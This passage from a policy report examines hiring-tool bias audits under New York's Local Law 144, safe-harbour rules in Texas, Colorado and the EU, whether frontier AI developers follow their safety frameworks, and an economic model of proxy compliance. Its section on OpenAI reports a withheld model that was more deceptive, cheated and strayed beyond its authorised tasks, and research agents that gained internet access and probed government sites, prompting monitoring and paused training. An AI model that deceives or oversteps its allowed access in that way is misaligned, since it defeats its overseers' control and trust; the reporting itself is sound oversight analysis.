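Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. These reports may make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

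An employer can have a sound financial reason not to publish an audit. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation could cost $547,500 a year, but only if the city acts. If the employer thinks there is a 2% chance of that, its expected fine is about $11,000. Publishing a ratio of 0.6, however, gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. If that adds a 5% chance of a $1 million claim, the expected cost is $50,000, and the employer's lawyer may well advise against publishing. (Both probabilities are invented.) The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

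### What auditors ran into

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The auditors' most practical problem was getting data. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records. Auditors therefore had to persuade a company that the law didn't oblige to help. Some employers had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible. One client lacked this data and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are.

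The auditors also disagreed about what independence required. Some helped clients fix the problems they found, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. For a few early audits, the employer used another of its own departments, on the grounds that a separate department was independent.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could very easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". Firms that sell compliance have noticed problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software to run the required tests, and they list data reliability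 and the choice of metrics among the issues that future laws should address.

The interviews also contain the best evidence in the law's favour. One auditor said the law had led clients to think about responsible AI and to record what they knew about a system in a single document. Auditors earn money from the law, so they have reason to speak well of it, but a count of published reports would not show this kind of change.

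### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The team of six spent hundreds of hours on this because they knew of no public register and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of a particular tool and job. Two of the six worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

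In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This seems to contradict Wright and colleagues, who found very few low ratios, but one study counted audits and the other counted single ratios. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio independently had the 2.3% chance of being low that they found, the chance that a report with 30 ratios contains at least one low one would be

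1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%

The close match is partly luck, because low ratios probably cluster in the same reports and the two samples differ. But both findings can be true, and a newspaper could use either to make hiring software look fair or biased.

Missing data is a bigger problem than the choice of statistic. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. Return to the tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and add 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one of them, the selection rate for women would be

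40 / (100 + 50) = 27%

and if it advanced all 50, the rate would be

(40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 60%

With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that included the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

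Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will differ little between large groups, so such an audit provides no evidence about how the tool treats real people.

The law also allows an auditor to pool records from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include results from the same analyses. Identical results were a warning sign in the leaked Delve drafts, but here pooling is a plausible innocent explanation. Even so, an applicant to JetBlue may learn little from the report about how JetBlue uses the tool.

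Most of these flaws don't break any rule. An employer can hire a qualified auditor, publish everything the law requires and still not know whether its tool discriminates. Yet one auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had reported a failure.

### How the city checked

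The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement up to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

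These were potential violations, not proven ones, and a single company may account for several. But the 32 companies were a favourable group to begin with. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the names came from the Cornell and ACLU research, so these were companies that had published an audit. An employer that kept its audit private, or wrongly declared itself exempt, wouldn't have been on the list. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and which carried out the HireVue audits with matching results.)

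The department mostly waited for complaints and received few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Before complaining, applicants must also suspect that software rejected them, which is hard when employers rarely post a notice. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers are complying.

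Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used this power. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have done more without a new law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, look for violations that nobody had reported, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those steps would have reached employers with no published audit. Without them, the most visible companies will probably get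 the closer scrutiny.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Research on outcomes is badly needed, since Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. But the bias audits are mainly meant to protect applicants, many of whom never become employees.

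### Texas protects companies that find their own violations

Legislators can also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows a named framework. The best-known American example for AI is in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026.

People sometimes describe the Texas rule as protection for any company that follows the NIST framework, but it is narrower than that. A court may not find a company liable under the Act if the company discovers its violation in one of four ways:

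- feedback from a developer, a user of the system or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a law firm's summary, calls this a "self-discovery" defence. A framework matters only when a company finds its violation through internal review, since one that finds it through testing or a customer complaint doesn't need a framework. The Act therefore gives companies good reason to test and less reason to buy compliance software.

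The defence also covers a limited range of violations. The Act's ban on discrimination applies only to companies that intend to discriminate, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. The vendor of the complaint-ranking software never meant to push badly written complaints to the bottom of the queue, so it wouldn't need the defence. The bank wouldn't need it either, because the Act treats a federally insured bank as complying with the discrimination rule if it follows banking law. Only the state can sue under the Act, and the defence doesn't apply to claims under other laws.

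A company that relies on its internal review will have to show that it "substantially complies" with the framework, a phrase the Act doesn't define. Compliance with the NIST documents will be hard to judge, because a company that skipped most of the suggested actions could say it had judged them irrelevant, as NIST permits. A court could examine whether that judgement was sensible, or it could accept a consultant's letter and well-organized paperwork as sufficient evidence.

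As written, the defence also doesn't require the company to fix what it found. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, and requires them to document the cure and change their policies to prevent a repeat. Penalties for a violation that a company can't cure range from $80,000 to $200,000.

### Colorado drops its framework defence

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. It required companies to manage the risk of discrimination by "high-risk" systems, and following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would have helped them defend themselves in court. The law never took effect. Industry objected to the cost, and Elon Musk's company x.AI sued to block it. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it during the case, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused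 on Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, and in July National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) still gave its effective date as 1 January 2027.

The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no defence for following a framework. It also provides that complying with its own rules is no defence under any other law. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, still recommends the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as sound practice but acknowledges that following them is "no longer a codified legal defense in Colorado". A seller that cites the 2024 law to promise legal protection there is out of date.

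The legislature removed both the defence and the duty to run a risk-management programme. The remaining duties are easier for an individual to check. A company that uses automated technology to influence an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan, must tell the person beforehand. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. The reviewer must have the training to judge the case and the authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply default to the software's output. The complaint vendor's first bias reviewer lacked this kind of authority, because they could object to a release but not stop it.

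Someone who asks for a review and hears nothing knows that something is wrong, while most applicants in New York don't. But the law helps only people who know they have lost something and ask for a review. It won't help the bank's customers, because it exempts customer service triage as a routine process unless the triage materially affects access to a service such as a loan.

Enforcement could be as weak as it is in New York. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, on the assumption that the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

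### Europe waits for its standards

The EU's AI Act gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised standards, which Europe's standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. If a lender follows a quality-management standard that the Commission has listed, regulators will presume that its quality management meets the Act, but not that its credit-scoring model is accurate enough. Regulators can also overturn the presumption with evidence. If they test the model and find that it wrongly rejects a fifth of good borrowers, the lender can't use its quality manual as a defence.

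The Texas defence excuses a company that has broken the law, while the EU's presumption only makes it easier for a company to show that it has obeyed the law. In the EU, public officials also decide which standards count, whereas Texas accepts any "nationally or internationally recognized" framework and leaves the courts to settle disputes over which ones qualify.

A drawback of the European approach became obvious in 2026. The standards were late, and lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements so that companies wouldn't have to meet them without the standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the delay in preparing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Future of Life Institute's page on the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says the law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December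 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The presumption was supposed to be optional, since a company may prove its compliance in some other way. In practice, the start of the legal duties came to depend on the standards. Companies help write European standards, so they can influence both when the duties begin and what they contain. If a committee takes two extra years because its members honestly disagree, the effect on a person whom a biased model turns down for a loan is the same as if they had delayed on purpose.

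### Whether protection makes companies more careful

A good safe harbour gives companies clear duties and a reason to carry them out. "Reasonable care" is hard to plan for, because a company may not learn what it means until a court rules against it. A small vendor without lawyers benefits from knowing in advance which steps will count as reasonable care.

Protection can also make companies more willing to look for faults. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a vendor's product has a hidden fault that could cost it $1 million in claims for harm already done. If the vendor never looks, an outsider has a 10% chance of finding the fault, so the expected cost is

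0.2 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

If the vendor tests the product, it will find the fault and leave a written record. If that record raises the chance of a successful claim to 50%, the expected cost is $100,000, plus perhaps $10,000 for the test. A vendor that cares only about money will not test, unless testing prevents enough future harm to make up the difference. If the law protects vendors that find their own faults, testing costs only $10,000 and becomes the cheaper choice.

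Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered a safe harbour for audits under a local law in New York, so an employer that published a bad result risked a lawsuit. Some employers paid for an audit and then kept the results private. A safe harbour might have led more employers to publish their results, but it would also have deprived rejected applicants of a possible claim. A fair safe harbour would require the employer to fix the tool, and might protect it only from penalties, not from having to compensate people it had harmed.

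The argument for protection is much weaker when a company only has to adopt a framework, because the companies most likely to break the law then have the most to gain. If a careful vendor has a 2% chance of a $200,000 penalty, protection is worth $4,000 to it. For a careless vendor with a 30% chance, it is worth $60,000. If the paperwork costs $20,000, only the careless vendor will buy it, much as untrustworthy websites were more likely to buy privacy seals. The Texas rule partly avoids this, because a vendor that never looks for violations won't discover many. But the rule also counts feedback from outsiders as discovery, so a careless vendor could wait for someone to complain.

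Courts may also come to treat the paperwork as evidence of care, as Lauren Edelman found they did with equal-opportunity policies. The vendor of the complaint software could show a judge a certificate, a reviewer with real authority and a test score of 94%. A customer whose badly written complaint sat unread for months would have to persuade the court that all three missed the fault, probably without access to the software.

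A legislature that wants a safe harbour could reduce this risk by protecting only companies that test their systems on the people affected and repair the problems they find within a fixed time. A certificate alone would then not be enough, and the judge could ask the vendor for its results on real complaints.

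## Whether frontier AI developers follow their own safety frameworks

The vendor of the complaint software probably didn't train the language model inside it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and the bank has even less chance of inspecting their work than its vendor's. The main published limits on what these companies release are the safety frameworks they write for themselves. (Some of them also hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but that standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.)

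California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) warns that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

### From a threshold to a decision

A framework is usually an if-then rule. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has that capability, the developer must not release it until a specified safeguard is in place.

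OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews both and makes a recommendation, which top management can reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

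Each step in applying a safety framework leaves room for judgement. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into more than half of a set of well-defended computer networks. The developer chose half, but could have chosen a third. It tests the model on 20 networks, and the model gets into nine. That is below the threshold, but a model with a true success rate of 60% would get into nine or fewer in about 13% of such tests. A team that gave the model better tools might have got a higher score. Even if the model had got into 12, somebody would still have to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

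Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat, so a model that matches a dangerous rival might not trigger it. In most of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read, phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" qualify the commitment to pause.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the tests cause as much trouble as the wording. In the post introducing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they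 finish. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases.

Some discretion is unavoidable, because developers write these rules for abilities that no model has yet. But that discretion lets a developer release a model that may be unsafe without clearly breaking a rule, and an outsider will have trouble telling whether the developer weighed the risk carefully or just reached the conclusion that suited it.

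### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of whether companies keep voluntary promises, though it covers an earlier and broader set of commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as red teaming, security and public reporting. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed, but xAI did not. The study split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and gave a point only where the company's own public documents contained enough evidence.

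OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. The best average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but most companies that make no such products got full marks for it.

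Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. A company that scored zero for security may have left its weights unprotected, or it may have sensibly kept its defences secret. The commitments were also so vague that the two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of their scores. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about 50% of the time, since roughly half the answers were "yes".

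A point also doesn't show that the promise made any difference. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did, partly so that readers can see whether the promise changed anything.

### Rating the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work for SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%.

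Aviation had decades to develop its practices, so low scores against its standards are not surprising. But a framework that combined the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could promise a good deal more than they do. Some of those promises may be cheap, though. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, and a company with less capable models is less likely to have to carry out a costly commitment. (SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.)

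A developer may not follow its own framework, even if the framework scores highly. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share test results.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a four-point scale, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta came fourth, and xAI came seventh with an F. Nobody else can reproduce the grades, because the experts weighted the evidence at their own discretion and their individual grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI was one of four companies that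 didn't answer the institute's survey. This may have lowered its score.

Both ratings rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest. They differ on Google DeepMind and Meta because SaferAI rewarded Meta's more explicit commitments, while the institute also considered research and testing. The agreement on Anthropic and OpenAI is less reassuring than it looks because both ratings depend largely on what companies choose to publish.

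### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI has withheld at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. In September 2026 it cancelled the release planned for October because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

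Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI money. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially on work without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it had other new products to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

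OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. After its first pause, which lasted two weeks, OpenAI had introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must stop the run if they can't rule out danger in another 30 minutes. The security upgrades from the first pause proved insufficient, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

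The Preparedness Framework may not have driven either decision. Its rule for models still in training depends on a "Critical" capability, but OpenAI attributed the September pause to a security failure. It attributed the cancelled release to alignment tests, not to a model crossing the "High" threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. The framework may still have helped indirectly, by providing the company with testers and a habit of reviewing their results before release.

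OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, though they don't show that its stated reasons were insincere. Its agents had probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that employees had resigned, former researchers had issued widely read warnings, and the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and to let officials approve access customer by customer.

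A rough calculation shows how much an outsider should learn from such a decision. Suppose a developer whose framework really binds it would shelve a deceptive model 90% of the time. A developer that cared only about its reputation might do so 60% of the time, since customers would soon notice that the model lied. Someone who began by thinking either kind equally likely should now put the chance that the framework binds at

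0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

which is only slightly higher than before. If the danger had been invisible to customers, the second developer might have held back only 10% of the time, and the same calculation would give 90%. The most informative decisions are therefore the ones in which a developer gives up a product that customers would have liked, over a fault they would never have found. Those are also the decisions it can most easily keep quiet about.

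Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't go on sale, but they couldn't watch the training stop on 20 September. They learned about the test results from OpenAI and journalists.

The tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests hadn't caught and that appeared during limited use inside the company. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. The pause is a good sign that OpenAI is willing to stop, but the model was evidently not safe even though it had passed the old tests.

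OpenAI's pauses don't show that it is more careful than a rival that never paused. Anthropic argues that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That could be true, but a developer that monitored its models badly would also see little reason to pause.

### Loosening the rules

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. All five of the large developers below have done something of the kind.

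| Developer | What it loosened | Did it explain why? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause on its own (February 2026) | Yes, at length |
| OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Yes, when it updated the framework |
| Google DeepMind | Removed numbers from several thresholds, and replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" | No clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues |
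| Meta | Weakened or voided its pledge to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute | Not that is publicly known |
| xAI | Replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" share documents with testers | No clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues |

Anthropic gave the fullest reasons. Besides citing the ambiguous thresholds, it wrote that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. It pointed to a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It now publishes the steps it plans to take whatever its rivals do separately from those it recommends for the whole industry.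 One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument against pausing alone is serious. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful companies. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing, and Anthropic removed its promise before reaching the levels where it would have been hardest to keep.

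People also disagree about how firm the promise had been. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked them and its own contribution to the risk would be small. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company "to a mast". That is one person's memory, but any customer or regulator who heard the same would have trusted the policy more than its text justified.

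Google DeepMind's new version also lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors already offer. Each such step can be small and the total large. If two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10% more risk than the other's latest, then after ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

although neither ever accepted more than a 10% increase. Developers do have a reason for such clauses, since a fixed limit could put a careful company out of the race without making anyone safer.

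xAI's change is the hardest to defend on timing. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which came out in July, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. A company may revise a draft, and xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen. However, it would have been easier to believe if xAI had explained this before the release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that xAI still had numerical thresholds but didn't specify what it would do if a model crossed them. The same report called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive but its trigger too high, with no clear account of who decides.

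Legal penalties may make frameworks vaguer. If California can fine a developer for each violation of its own framework, a cautious lawyer will prefer to write what the developer "may" do rather than what it "will" do. Developers have also begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. If courts apply the fines only to the documents written for regulators, the practices that go beyond the law will remain voluntary.

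### What an outside audit would need

An auditor with access to a developer's records could settle some of these questions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses four categories of information: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Roughly, these cover who is responsible, what the written procedures require, what staff did, and how the models behave.

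To check whether staff followed the framework, the auditor needs operational records, such as the messages that testers and managers exchanged before a release decision. For GPT-6.1 Astra, these might show whether staff cited the framework or mostly discussed bad publicity. The auditor would also need the records for models that OpenAI did release, to see whether any had done just as badly on the same tests.

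Checking whether the safeguards work is a technical task that may require close access to the model. This is also the riskiest kind of access, because a stolen copy of the weights could do great harm. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit it, but they can also use that reason to avoid scrutiny.

Access determines how much an auditor can conclude. With "limited assurance", an auditor reports only that nothing suggested the developer had skipped a required test. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor states that the developer ran the required tests, which takes much more evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one. It also calls for auditors to have deep, secure access and for checks to continue as the risks change.

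Existing commitments to outside review are weak. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could show whether staff followed the policy, but not whether the policy reduced the danger. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues rated had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

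Anthropic's version 3.0 goes further by providing for outside review. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must publicly review a version with few or no redactions. When Anthropic announced this in February 2026, none of its models required such a review, though it was running pilots. The reviewers will judge Anthropic's reasoning and decisions, but seeing the complete report doesn't necessarily give them access to the records behind it.

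Anthropic will also appoint the reviewers. It says they must be free of major conflicts of interest and have an incentive to be honest. In Gujarat, however, formal rules were not enough while plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. The Gujarat experiment's reforms would be harder to apply to frontier AI, because few people can test these models well and many of those people may hope to work for the models' developers.

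Auditors would also benefit from a record of what the developer believed before it knew the outcome. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI calls full safety cases, which argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable, an "aspirational north star". Even a short document would help if it stated which test results would make the developer stop, and if the developer gave an auditor a dated copy before the run.

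## Why vendors stop at the visible requirement, and which rules change that

A frontier developer that holds the records of its own tests controls both how much an auditor can find out and how much work goes into making its models safe. The vendor of the complaint software has the same two choices. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) modeled mathematically what a profit-seeking vendor would choose. In the model, the vendor lets outsiders check exactly as much as customers require, and it may do far too little to reduce harm. They call this "proxy compliance", and it can happen without dishonesty or poor planning.

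### The choices and the payoffs

The vendor moves first, choosing how far outsiders can check the product (auditability) and how much to do to reduce harm (mitigation). The customer sees both choices and decides whether to buy and, if so, how closely to monitor the product. Harm may then occur, and a regulator penalises the vendor if usable evidence turns up.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
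|---|---|---|
| t | Auditability | The vendor chooses |
| e | Mitigation | The vendor chooses |
| m | Monitoring | The customer chooses |
| t̄ | The floor, the least auditability customers accept | 0.2 |
| θ | Chance of harm without mitigation | 0.6 |
| α, β | How much auditability and monitoring add to the evidence | 1 each |
| λF | Size of the penalty when there is evidence | 1 |
| Δ | Extra exposure to penalties from independent audits | 0 or 1 |
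| κ | How much of the harm falls on the customer | 1 |
| δ | Share of its loss the customer can recover with evidence | 1 |
| s | Cost of switching to another vendor | 9 or 1 |
| k_t, k_e, k_m | How fast the costs of t, e and m rise | 1 each |

The chance of harm that remains after mitigation is

q = θ − e

which can't fall below zero. The chance that usable evidence turns up is

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

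so auditability and monitoring both make evidence more likely, but each further step adds less than the one before. With auditability of 0.2 and no monitoring, p is 18%.

The vendor's profit is

B − k_t·t²/2 − k_e·e²/2 − λF·q·(p + Δ)

where B is what it earns from the sale. The next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation, and the last is the expected penalty. An independent auditor adds Δ to that last term, because the auditor can find evidence even if the vendor's records are thin and the customer isn't looking.

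The customer's gain is

V − I − k_m·m²/2 − κ·q·[1 − p·δ/(1 + s)]

where V is the product's value to the customer and I is the cost of installing it. The last term is the customer's expected loss from harm, less whatever it recovers. Evidence is only useful to a customer that can act on it, for instance by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. High switching costs make those threats less credible, so the model divides δ by 1 + s. A bank that could recover its whole loss if it were free to leave recovers half when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9.

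### Why the vendor does no more than it must

Customers in the model buy only if auditability reaches the floor, so a vendor that wants the sale has to meet it. Exceeding the floor earns the vendor nothing, costs more and makes evidence against it easier to find. Customers monitor slightly less when the vendor's records are better, but the reduction is never enough to offset the added risk to the vendor. The vendor therefore chooses t = t̄. If the bank requires a certificate and a summary of test results, the vendor will provide those and keep its logs to itself.

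Mitigation has no floor. The vendor spends on it until the next step would cost more than it saves in penalties, which gives

e = (λF / k_e) × (H + Δ)

H = p + (1 − p) × βm/(1 + βm)

The first part of H, p, reflects the direct saving, since less harm means fewer penalties. The second part is a bonus for visible care, because a customer that sees less danger monitors less and so finds less evidence of any remaining harm.

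If each harm costs society 1, increasing mitigation, e, is worth the cost until e reaches 1/k_e or removes all the harm. A vendor certain to pay a penalty of 1 for each harm would choose the same amount. But if evidence turns up only a fifth of the time, the vendor behaves roughly as if four-fifths of the harm didn't exist.

The customer's monitoring follows a similar rule:

k_m·m = κ·q·β × δ/(1 + s) × exp(−αt − βm)

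A larger s makes the right-hand side smaller, so the customer monitors less. This produces less evidence, and the vendor does less mitigation. Lock-in, a customer's dependence on a product it can't easily leave, can therefore increase harm while the vendor's certificate stays the same. But Burnat and Davidson point out that vendors can get away with too little mitigation even when switching is fairly easy, if independent checks are weak.

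### The example in numbers

With the values in the symbol table, the best mitigation for society is 0.6, which removes all the harm. Burnat and Davidson calculate the first three cases below. The fourth uses their equations with a floor of 0.5.

| Case | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs (s = 9), no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching (s = 1), no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
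| Easier switching and independent audit (Δ = 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High switching costs, no independent audit, floor raised to 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

In the third case, the audit alone removes all the harm, so the other reform isn't needed. An audit strength of about 0.42 is enough at any level of switching costs, because auditability at the floor already supplies 0.18 of the required 0.6. The example's Δ of 1 is well above that threshold.

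In the fourth case, the customer monitors at 0.0116, so p is about 0.400 and mitigation is

e = 0.400 + 0.600 × 0.0116/1.0116 ≈ 0.41

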